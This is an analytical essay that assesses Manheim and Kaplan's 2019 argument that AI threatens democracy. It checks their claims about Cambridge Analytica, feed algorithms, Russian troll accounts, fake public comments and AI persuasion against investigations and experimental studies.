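# Karl Manheim and Lyric Kaplan on AI, disinformation and the manipulation of elections

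## The argument that AI threatens self-government

In *Artificial Intelligence: Risks to Privacy and Democracy* (2019), published in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, Karl Manheim and Lyric Kaplan argue that artificial intelligence (AI) harms self-government by giving campaigns, companies and foreign governments new ways to steer voters without their knowledge. The article grew out of a lecture in Osaka in April 2018, a month after newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns. At the time of publication, Manheim was a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, and Kaplan, a graduate of the school, practised privacy and data security law at the firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Kaplan returned to the subject in a 2025 essay.

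Most writers who were then trying to explain the 2016 US election focused on social media. Elaine Kamarck, whom Manheim and Kaplan cite, described Russian interference as an assault through social media in the Brookings Institution's *Malevolent soft power, AI, and the threat to democracy* (2018), and treated AI as a danger still to come. Manheim and Kaplan argued that AI had already helped to corrupt an election, using the same data and techniques that advertisers use to sell goods. Their position is bolder than Kamarck's because it is a claim about past events, which others can check.

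### The steps of the argument

The authors do not number their steps. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Self-government needs voters who make their own choices, a freedom that the authors call decisional privacy. It also needs a public that argues from shared facts and trusts the institutions that supply them.
2. AI makes covert influence cheaper, more exact and harder to trace. Software can merge scattered records into a profile of each voter, fit a message to the profile and send it through accounts that hide the sender.
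3. Platforms profit from the same machinery. They sell access to users' data and attention, and false stories hold attention very well, so the companies have little reason to police them.
4. The law does not stop any of this. Congress passed its last major privacy statute in 1986, the US Constitution mostly restrains government and not private companies, and election law relies on disclosure of who pays, which covert online spending escapes.
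5. Consent and trust therefore both decay. Votes come to reflect somebody else's design, and citizens who no longer believe the press or the government stop acting together.

The argument is weakest between its second step and its fifth. Cheap and untraceable influence changes an election only if it changes minds or turnout, and Manheim and Kaplan mostly infer that it does from the volume of adverts, accounts and shares. On the effect itself, they say only that manipulation on social media "likely played a role" in 2016. They also concede that some influence campaigns are "just good old psychological warfare", which leaves open how much AI adds.

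### Where persuasion ends

The moral force of these steps depends on two distinctions. One is a continuum of influence "from persuasion to manipulation to coercion". Conventional advertising is near the harmless end. Behavioural advertising, which uses data about each person to choose their adverts, moves further along it as the data grows more detailed, until it creates "wants" that people mistake for their own reasoned choices. Manheim and Kaplan apply the same continuum to voting, but they do not define its three terms and say only that philosophers dispute the boundaries.

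The scale also combines two different wrongs, coercion and manipulation. Coercion works by threat, so its victim has to know about it. An employer who wants to control how workers vote by threatening to sack them has to tell them so. Manipulation works best when nobody notices it. More data makes a covert advert more manipulative, but it never turns the advert into a threat. This distinction matters to legislators because the law already punishes voter intimidation and protects persuasion, including persuasion by fear and flattery. The hard cases all lie between the two, where the scale has no dividing line, and a rule against appeals to emotion would cover most campaign speeches.

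Manheim and Kaplan's test for campaign data comes closer to something a legislator could use. They accept that most campaigns now rely on data and algorithms. A legitimate campaign, they say, does so in ways that are "mostly overt and traceable", with data that is public, lawfully obtained and at least partly anonymised. An illegitimate campaign uses data covertly, often after obtaining it improperly, and tries to make the source impossible to identify.

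In practice, data can have some of these properties without the others. The emails that Russian hackers stole in 2016 were obtained illegally, but everyone could then read them. The analytics firm Crimson Hexagon claimed to have lawfully collected more than a trillion posts and images from social media, yet Manheim and Kaplan present such work as a short step from manipulation. Whether data counts as "lawfully obtained" also depends on law that they consider too weak, because data passes the test wherever the law lets platforms trade it. Anonymity is no better as a criterion, since they argue elsewhere in the article that AI re-identifies people in anonymised records so easily that public anonymity is "an illusion at best".

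Traceability is the remaining option. A legislature can require political advertisers to disclose who paid, and a regulator can check whether they did. But such a rule would still allow a manipulative message as long as its sponsor was disclosed.

### Four routes, and the hacking of 2016

Manheim and Kaplan name four routes by which the harm reaches elections:

- hacking election systems, to steal or corrupt information;
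- "hacking the mind", which means profiling voters and microtargeting them, that is, sending different messages to small groups or individuals chosen by data about them;
- "fake news", their term for topical content that is fabricated, distorted, misleading or out of context, including deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images);
- the decline of trusted institutions, above all the press.

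Of the threats Manheim and Kaplan describe, the hacking of election systems is the best documented but the least connected to AI. They report that in 2016 Russian operatives tried to penetrate election software and equipment in at least 21 states, attacked a voting software company, broke into the emails of a hundred local election officials and reached at least one campaign finance database. The operatives relied mainly on leaking material taken from the Democratic National Committee's servers and from the email account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Nothing in this account required AI. One technique mentioned is spearphishing, in which a deceptive email tricks a chosen target into letting the attacker in. On the role of AI, Manheim and Kaplan cite general statements about cybercrime, such as a consultancy's predictions for 2018 and a CBS News report that AI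 was helping hackers to outpace election officials, none of which describes the 2016 break-ins.

### The press, news feeds and echo chambers

The route through institutions is slower and involves more steps. Manheim and Kaplan write that the established press developed norms of objectivity and balance over the twentieth century. Digital publishing then let in competitors who challenged those norms and cut into the profits that paid for them. False stories and the habit of calling true stories fake wore down trust. In 2016 figures that Manheim and Kaplan cite, 51 per cent of Democrats and only 14 per cent of Republicans trusted the mass media. Social media feeds filled the gap left by the press. Ranking software determines what each user sees and measures success by views and clicks. Users end up in echo chambers, and many, Manheim and Kaplan say, "are never exposed to contrary views".

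In Manheim and Kaplan's account, AI's main role is to rank feeds. But they are inconsistent about how much this matters, because they attribute echo chambers to the "self-selection" that social media allow. If users sort themselves, a different algorithm will not bring them back together. Researchers have since tested both parts of the claim by studying how one-sided feeds are and whether the ranking changes what people think.

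The largest tests came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got about half of all content from like-minded sources but still got about 15 per cent from sources on the other side. They then cut the like-minded content by about a third for some 23,000 users and saw no measurable change in political attitudes. A companion study, described in Bocconi University's *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, switched off Facebook's ranking altogether, also without a measurable effect on attitudes. But ranking and resharing strongly shaped exposure to political content, according to the summary of the 2020 experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based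 Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025).

Those null results come from taking the ranked feed away, but any effects may persist in people who have used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both adding and removing the ranking. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the accounts people followed probably explain the difference. The ranked feed promoted conservative activists and demoted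 traditional news outlets, and users began to follow the activists and kept following them after the ranking was removed.

This is the best support so far for Manheim and Kaplan's picture of a feed that displaces the press and shifts opinion. It offers less support for the idea of an echo chamber, because neither switch changed users' party allegiance or their affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party relative to one's own). The researchers suggest that party loyalty may need more than seven weeks to change.

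Other studies do find an effect on hostility, though it is usually small. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. The ranked political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and the ranked tweets as a whole left readers feeling somewhat worse about the other side (0.17 standard deviations). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants for six months around the 2024 election. The new rankings lowered affective polarisation by an average of 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, so a platform's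 income may depend less on divisive ranking than the argument assumes. Manheim and Kaplan single out YouTube's recommendations as a source of conspiracy theories. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports YouTube experiments on gun policy and the minimum wage, in which short-term exposure had limited effects on polarisation.

There is stronger evidence that platforms control what people see. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 audits with dummy accounts and found that the partisan skew was not symmetrical between accounts primed with Republican material and those primed with Democratic material. Because dummy accounts have no opinions to change, the audits cannot show whether the feeds persuade people. *Demographic Divides in Political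 Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) notes that a 2021 Facebook update reduced the visibility of political and civic news, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports the result stated in its title. On this evidence, Manheim and Kaplan's worry about private gatekeepers looks sounder than their worry about echo chambers. Trials lasting a few weeks or months cannot settle the claim that a public that relies on feeds gradually loses a shared set of facts.

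### The Democracy Index

Manheim and Kaplan open and close the article with evidence of long-term democratic decline from the Democracy Index. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a sister company of The Economist, publishes the index annually and rates 167 countries out of ten. Manheim and Kaplan write that half the world's countries scored lower in the 2017 index, including the United States, which fell from "full democracy" to "flawed democracy" because of an "erosion of confidence in government and public institutions". They add that Russian interference and Cambridge Analytica played "a large part" in this disaffection.

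The index reports, however, show that the downgrade came a year earlier. In the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2016*, the US score fell from 8.05 to 7.98, below the 8.00 threshold. The score was still 7.98 in the *Democracy Index 2017*, so the United States was not among the 89 countries whose scores fell that year.

The error about causes matters more than the error about the date. The words about eroding confidence come from a passage on the Vietnam war, Watergate, the Iraq wars, the financial crisis and repeated government shutdowns. In the 2016 edition, the Economist Intelligence Unit reported that Americans' trust in government had fallen from 77 per cent in 1964 to 19 per cent in 2015, and judged that the score would have dropped below 8.00 even without a presidential election. Its analysts also criticised commentators who treated Trump and Brexit voters as dupes and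 so avoided asking why those voters were discontented. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, too late to have lowered confidence in 2016.

The latest rating, in the EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), puts the United States at 7.65, in 34th place. That is its lowest score in the Pew Research Center's compiled series, which starts at 8.22 in 2006. The EIU attributes the latest fall to actions of the Trump administration that weakened civil liberties and the working of government. Its discussion of the United States includes one sentence on social media algorithms, about their part in hardening opinions.

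Manheim and Kaplan conclude that the growing use of AI is "at least partly to blame" for democratic decline. The index cannot support that conclusion, because it rates elections, civil liberties, government, participation and political culture but does not measure AI use. Its scores also don't track AI use in any obvious way. Canadians use much the same platforms as Americans, yet Canada's score fell only from 9.15 in 2016 to 9.08 in 2025, while the American score fell by a third of a point. The worldwide decline paused in 2025, after AI had come into general use. These comparisons give no reason to blame AI, though too much else changed for them to rule out its influence.

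Manheim and Kaplan describe AI as a tool, no more inherently bad than electricity. AI "is not itself the culprit", they write, and the harm depends on who uses it and for what purpose. They call climate change a more existential threat and distance themselves from writers who fear that AI could end the human species. Still, they warned in 2019 that without a national debate and some kind of legislation, privacy and democracy could within a decade "exist mostly in our memory".

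## Profiling and microtargeting voters

The second of Manheim and Kaplan's four routes, "hacking the mind", begins with a psychographic profile. This is an estimate of a voter's personality and attitudes, made from data, that a campaign uses to choose which messages to send. They call Cambridge Analytica "the poster child for inappropriate use of data". They write that the firm profiled 230 million Americans, and that the campaigns of Donald Trump and two of his Republican rivals, Ben Carson and Ted Cruz, used the profiles. They describe free will as "the obstacle here" and say that AI can help overcome it.

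Their account relies on press reports, many of which repeated what the firm's executives and former staff had said about it. Better evidence came in October 2020, when Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, sent Parliament a letter with an annex reconstructing what the firm had done. Her office, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is Britain's data protection regulator and had examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. Its findings (ICO, 2020) make it possible to separate the documented parts of each step in the method from the firm's sales claims.

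### How Cambridge Analytica built its profiles

The data came from a personality quiz. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a Facebook app that scored people on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. About 300,000 people worldwide used it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings, so Kogan obtained data about far more people than had agreed to take part. Facebook put the total at up to 87 million. Manheim and Kaplan describe them as 87 million American users, but the ICO gives that figure as a worldwide estimate, including at least a million people in Britain. In June 2014 Kogan's company signed a contract to sell data to SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent group. It eventually handed over data on about 30 million registered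 US voters.

The next step was to build a model linking quiz results to Facebook activity. Kogan had each quiz-taker's trait scores and a list of the pages that person had "liked". Software can learn which likes tend to go with which scores and then estimate the traits of friends who never took the quiz. AI contributed most at this step, but the step also introduces errors. The ICO found that SCL's models had some success in predicting the attributes of people whose data had trained them, but judged that their accuracy for anyone else "was likely much lower". Almost all of the 30 million voters were outside the training data.

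SCL then matched Kogan's records by name, date of birth and location to the voter files and consumer data it already held. A finished record could include a voter's address, age, voting history, likely party and predicted personality. The company claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adults, and Manheim and Kaplan repeat both numbers without attributing them to the firm. The ICO thought the claim was probably exaggerated. In a partial list of SCL's data from September 2015, the broadest files covered 160 million people, and the most detailed held about 3,000 items on each of 100 million. Someone who appeared in every file with a listed number of items per person would have had about 4,100 items, ten of them psychographic.

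SCL's analysts scored everyone in the database for partisanship and other attributes, using likes such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association", and grouped similar people into audiences for adverts. They worked mostly with free, widely used software, and the ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. Internal messages showed that some employees doubted the models' accuracy and worried about what their leaders were telling the public.

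The evidence is weakest for the adverts. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election, and understood that SCL had placed Facebook adverts for demographic groups chosen with the help of the profiles. But investigators could not determine whether any specific data from Kogan was used in any specific part of a campaign. Manheim and Kaplan write that the firm ran "up to 50,000 pinpoint ad variants each day". They give no separate source for this number, which does not appear in the Commissioner's letter. Even an accurate count would prove little, because software can generate thousands of variants by changing a picture or the colour of a button.

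Manheim and Kaplan do treat chief executive Alexander Nix's claim to have put Trump in the White House as a boast. But they cite an Atlantic article headlined "Not Even Cambridge Analytica Believed Its Hype" only to support a sentence about which candidates used the profiles. They also wrongly identify Steve Bannon, a co-founder of the firm, as Trump's chief of staff. Bannon was chief strategist in the White House, and the first chief of staff was Reince Priebus. It is also doubtful that Christopher Wylie, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell were the principal researchers behind the harvest, as Manheim and Kaplan say. The ICO describes Wylie as an employee of SCL, the buyer, and attributes the app to Kogan without mentioning Kosinski or Stillwell.

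The breach of privacy was real, whether or not the profiles were useful. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty in Britain, and Nix is barred from serving as a company director for seven years.

### Brexit and the limits of the investigation

Manheim and Kaplan's introduction refers to Cambridge Analytica's profiling of Facebook users in the 2016 votes "in Britain and the United States". The ICO found that the firm took no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data belonging to UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union. The firm did a limited analysis of UKIP's membership data for the campaign group Leave.EU. The Commissioner concluded that the firm could not have used the data Kogan had supplied, because it was about American voters. SCL considered profiling British voters in the same way in 2014 but apparently never did so.

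Ian Lucas, a former member of the parliamentary committee that examined the affair, thought the investigation shallow. Lucas (2020), in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, complained that the Commissioner had promised a full report but produced a letter limited mainly to specific questions. Many of these concerned AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had worked for both SCL and several pro-Brexit campaigns. Lucas objected that the Commissioner had accepted the firm's assurance that it kept those campaigns' data separate, while Canada's privacy regulator had found that the firm lacked adequate consent to pass Vote Leave's data to Facebook. Committee members raised similar points in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021). Denham replied that the letter completed a series of three earlier reports, and that her office had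 not found a close relationship between AggregateIQ and Cambridge Analytica at the time of the referendum.

These objections do not settle what AggregateIQ did. They lend little support to the claim in Manheim and Kaplan's introduction, because Lucas also wrote that informed inquirers had never alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns.

Lucas also complained that the letter neglected newer evidence about data targeting, such as a 2020 Channel 4 News report alleging that the Trump campaign had tried to discourage Black Americans from voting. Deterrence fits Manheim and Kaplan's concern with covert influence better than personality profiling does. A campaign that wants some of its opponent's supporters to stay at home does not have to change their preference, and it can use race, address and voting history to choose whom to discourage, without any psychological model.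 A list of people to deter is evidence of what a campaign intended, but to know how many stayed at home because of its adverts, researchers would need a comparable group who never saw them.

### Facebook's turnout experiment

Such a comparison exists for a message that encouraged voting. Manheim and Kaplan write that Facebook conducted an experiment in "digital gerrymandering" in 2010, borrowing the phrase from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. The experiment took place, but Zittrain used the phrase for something he feared Facebook might do later.

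On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook and a group of academics randomly divided about 61 million adult American users into three groups. About 60 million saw a message with a link to polling places, a button marked "I Voted" and pictures of friends who had clicked it. About 600,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and a similar number saw no message. Robert Bond and colleagues, who published the results in Nature in 2012, then checked a sample of users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message. The message without pictures had no effect. Including people who voted because their friends had, the researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes.

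Zittrain asked what would happen if Facebook showed such a message only to supporters of the candidate it preferred. In the 2010 experiment, recipients were chosen at random, so Democrats and Republicans on the site were equally likely to see it. His warning is still fair, because Facebook would only need to guess each user's party, outsiders would struggle to detect the targeting, and the experiment had shown that the message worked.

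### Does tailoring a message make it more persuasive?

Experiments on microtargeting have to separate two quantities that Manheim and Kaplan do not distinguish. The first is the persuasion effect of a message, which is the difference in attitude or vote, in percentage points, between people who saw it and comparable people who did not. The second is how much of that effect disappears when everybody gets the same well-written message, and only this measures how much a voter's profile adds to persuasion.

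Early results with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were mixed. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 tailor political messages to people's demographic attributes and found them no more persuasive than generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they cautioned that they had tested one model with one prompting method, and that later work might well find an advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

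By contrast, Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political adverts to readers' personalities, which is close to what Cambridge Analytica claimed to do. The matched adverts did slightly better across four studies. In a simulation based on the results, a typical improvement in matching moved 2,490 more people in every 100,000 past the middle of a five-point scale rating how persuasive the advert was. People can rate an advert as persuasive and keep their opinion, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. The advantage also seems hard to remove by disclosure. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that the advantage remained.

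A widely reported experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged short online debates for 900 people, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent without them. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant, and having them gave human debaters no measurable benefit. The researchers originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without, but they withdrew that finding in September 2026 after discovering a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The difference still points towards a benefit,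 but it could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

The best estimate of how much personalisation adds to persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study large enough to detect small differences. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers tried personalising the conversations by telling the model what a participant thought and why, by training models on personal data, and by building a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. These methods added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the overall persuasion effect, and none added more than one point. Instructing the model to argue with facts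 and evidence added 2.3 points over telling it only to be persuasive.

Many of those claims were wrong. Fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the models' claims across the study as accurate, but the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to concentrate on information. The errors seem to have resulted from making more claims. When the researchers instructed another model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive.

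Conversations with AI about candidates also change minds. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those researchers usually find for video adverts. Models backing right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which few voters would know in a covert campaign.

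Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots directly with adverts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models released in 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. However, the video lasted a minute at most, and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words to each participant.

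Much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the quantity of text it produces. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

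### Kaplan's forecast and a close election

In the 2025 essay, Kaplan predicts that AI will soon generate adverts in real time, "uniquely tailored to each specific individual" and based on that person's values, fears and hopes. Kaplan argues that such adverts will be more likely to influence behaviour. The essay again cites Cambridge Analytica as a demonstration of AI's power over voters, but does not mention what the Information Commissioner had since found.

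AI can influence behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to a model for about seven minutes, then gave them the chance to sign a real petition under their own names. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

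Whether tailoring would raise it further is uncertain. The same researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour, so the 0.43 points from the earlier study may not carry over to voting or signing. The closest thing to a test was a strategy that let the model choose among persuasion techniques during the conversation. It raised signing by 23.7 points, a modest gain over the 21.2 points for the best single technique. Kaplan's forecast also concerns adverts that differ in how they look and feel, while these experiments used text. The forecast may be right, but most of the measured effect of AI persuasion so far comes from conversation and the volume of argument, which work even when the persuader knows nothing about the person.

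Suppose one candidate beats another by 50,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the winner to the loser narrows the margin by two votes, so just over 25,000 switches would change the result. If the losing campaign could reach a million of the winner's voters who might be open to persuasion, it would need to convert just over 2.5 per cent of them.

If every point of movement on an attitude scale made one per cent of voters switch, which is a generous assumption, personalisation worth 0.43 points would produce 4,300 switches, about a sixth of the number required. A full conversation worth 9.4 points would produce 94,000. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, about 38,000 switches would last until polling day, still enough to win. Raising turnout is harder, because each additional voter changes the margin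 by only one vote rather than two. If prompts to vote had the direct effect measured on Facebook in 2010, the campaign would have to prompt nearly 13 million of its own supporters.

The real conversion rate is probably much lower, since people can move several points on a scale and still vote as they always have, and the other side can use the same tools. The campaign also has to get a million people to spend nine minutes each discussing politics with its chatbot, or 150,000 hours in all, whereas the experimenters paid their participants. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that competition for attention and voters' general distrust of political messages will keep the effect on elections small. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a consultancy could do what Cambridge Analytica advertised. It is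 less reassuring about the companies that run the chatbots because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these systems every week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

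## Bots, false news and deepfakes

Much of Manheim and Kaplan's evidence that AI played a part in the 2016 election concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts on social media. Manheim and Kaplan call its work a "highly adaptive AI operation" in which 3,841 accounts generated millions of pieces of false news, but the US indictment of the agency, one of their sources, describes an office full of people.

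### The Internet Research Agency

According to the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *Indictment* (2018), the agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation and finance. By July 2016, more than eighty employees worked on the project aimed at Americans. Staff called "specialists" posed as Americans online, working day and night shifts that matched US time zones. The agency circulated lists of American holidays so that the specialists could post suitable content. In June 2014 two employees toured the United States to gather intelligence for the work.

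An indictment contains only allegations, but Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, gave much the same account in the *Mueller Report* of 2019. He also found that specialists ran individual personas on Twitter while a separate network of bots, or accounts run by software, amplified existing content. The details are blacked out in the published report, so outsiders cannot judge how much the bots contributed. A simple script can repost messages, and neither the indictment nor the report describes software that wrote the posts or decided what they should say.

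The figure of 3,841 comes from a list that the House Intelligence Committee released in June 2018. In *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018) collected the tweets from the listed accounts, which they classed as troll accounts because people operated them. Of the 3,841, 1,034 posted nothing between June 2015 and the end of 2017. Another 1,472 posted mainly in languages other than English, usually Russian, and 24 had no part in the agency's political work. That left 1,311 accounts, about a third of the list, and 1.9 million tweets. In February 2019, Twitter removed 228 accounts from its own list and attributed them instead to a network in Venezuela, The Moscow Times (2019) reported.

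Many of the 1.9 million tweets contained opinion or wordplay rather than false news. Fifty-four accounts that posed as local news services posted about 30% of the tweets, mostly links to real regional outlets (one reported a new oil well in Kansas). Another 110 accounts played hashtag word games, sometimes with a political joke. More than half of the tweets came from 617 right-wing accounts, which backed Trump, and 230 left-wing accounts, many of which imitated the Black Lives Matter movement and attacked Hillary Clinton. The clearest fabrication was a 2015 story about poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys, which 122 accounts spread in about 10,000 tweets. Fact-checkers can correct little in divisive opinion, though it can still do harm.

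"Adaptive" is the most accurate word in Manheim and Kaplan's description. Linvill and Warren found that operators concentrated on one type of account at a time and switched as events changed. Left-wing and right-wing accounts posted heavily for at least 14 hours on the day before WikiLeaks began to release John Podesta's stolen emails. But the researchers attribute such shifts to how the agency allocated its effort, and compare the agency to a factory with interchangeable parts.

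### What Twitter users saw, and how they voted

Facebook estimated that 126 million people might have received the agency's content over two years. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of such exposure in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linking a survey of 1,496 Americans to their Twitter feeds. The polling firm YouGov questioned the same people three times, from April 2016 until just before the election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected every post made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and searched for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

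One per cent of respondents received 70 per cent of exposure to Russian accounts, and ten per cent received 98 per cent. Most of it came through retweets by ordinary users. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed contained none. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mainly reached people who already favoured its candidate.

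Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure changed more between the waves. They compared respondents' ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, and their positions on eight issues, including a border wall and tariffs on China. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in any of these. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

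The estimated effect on votes was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everybody else, a rise of 0.78 points among them would have moved the overall margin by about a third of a point, since a switched vote counts double in the margin. That would not have changed the result, because Clinton needed Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points, as well as the two states he won more narrowly.

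The study did not assign exposure to the Russian posts at random, so people with high exposure may have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a user's feed but not which ones the user read. They did not study Facebook or Instagram, where the agency ran groups with hundreds of thousands of followers. They also did not test the effect of the leaked emails, which reached voters largely through the press.

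Eady and colleagues also could not measure the campaign's indirect effects. They suggest that it may have done the most damage by convincing Americans that it had worked, and that their elections therefore could not be trusted. If so, inflated descriptions of the agency, such as "AI operation", add to the damage. Romania is a more drastic example. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate, Călin Georgescu. The court also cited irregular campaign finance. Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign changed.

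### False stories and invented comments

Manheim and Kaplan write that the top false election stories of 2016 drew 8,711,000 shares, reactions and comments on Facebook in three months, more than "the major news websites" did. The number comes from BuzzFeed News, whose much narrower comparison is quoted in the 2019 volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on Russia's use of social media. BuzzFeed compared the 20 most successful false stories with the 20 most successful election stories from 19 major news sites, and those 20 stories drew 7,367,000. Everything those sites published would have drawn far more. A hoax also tends to collect its engagement on one page, while the audience for a real event is split among dozens of outlets.

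Engagement is also a poor measure of belief, because people comment on stories to mock them. The committee cites an estimate by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow that false stories received 760 million clicks before the election, or about three for each American adult. Allcott and Gentzkow estimated that if a false story were as persuasive as a television advert, the stories in their database would have shifted vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point.

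In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Manheim and Kaplan write that 21 million of the 22 million comments "were fakes or sent by bots and organized campaigns". That phrase covers both forged comments and form letters that real people chose to sign. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of these, using marketing firms that attached real people's names to comments without their consent. A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality submitted another 7.7 million, using software that supplied invented names.

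The forgery of public comments was nearly as large as Manheim and Kaplan thought, but it required no AI. Officials invited the public to comment and did not check who was replying. Modern language models make the same fraud harder to spot, because investigators often find fake comments by looking for repeated wording, and a model can phrase each one differently.

Manheim and Kaplan's third claim is that retweets "are much more likely to contain false information than true information". It derives from a study that Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published in Science in 2018. They traced about 126,000 rumours on Twitter that fact-checking organisations had investigated, and found that users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet the false ones than the true ones. Manheim and Kaplan treat this comparison between individual stories as a finding about the share of all retweets that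 are false. If 5 of every 100 stories were false and each false story got 1.7 times as many retweets as a true one, only about 8 per cent of all retweets would carry a false story. The sample also left out ordinary news that nobody fact-checks.

Manheim and Kaplan omit another finding from the same study. When Vosoughi and colleagues used detection software to separate out the bots, they found that bots had spread true and false stories at about the same rate. People caused the difference, perhaps because false stories were more novel. Chengcheng Shao and colleagues, also in 2018, found a larger role for bots. They estimated that likely bots were 6 per cent of the accounts in their sample but posted 31 per cent of the tweets linking to unreliable sources, often in the first moments after an article appeared. The two results are compatible because bots can help a story spread early on, but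 it needs human users to keep spreading.

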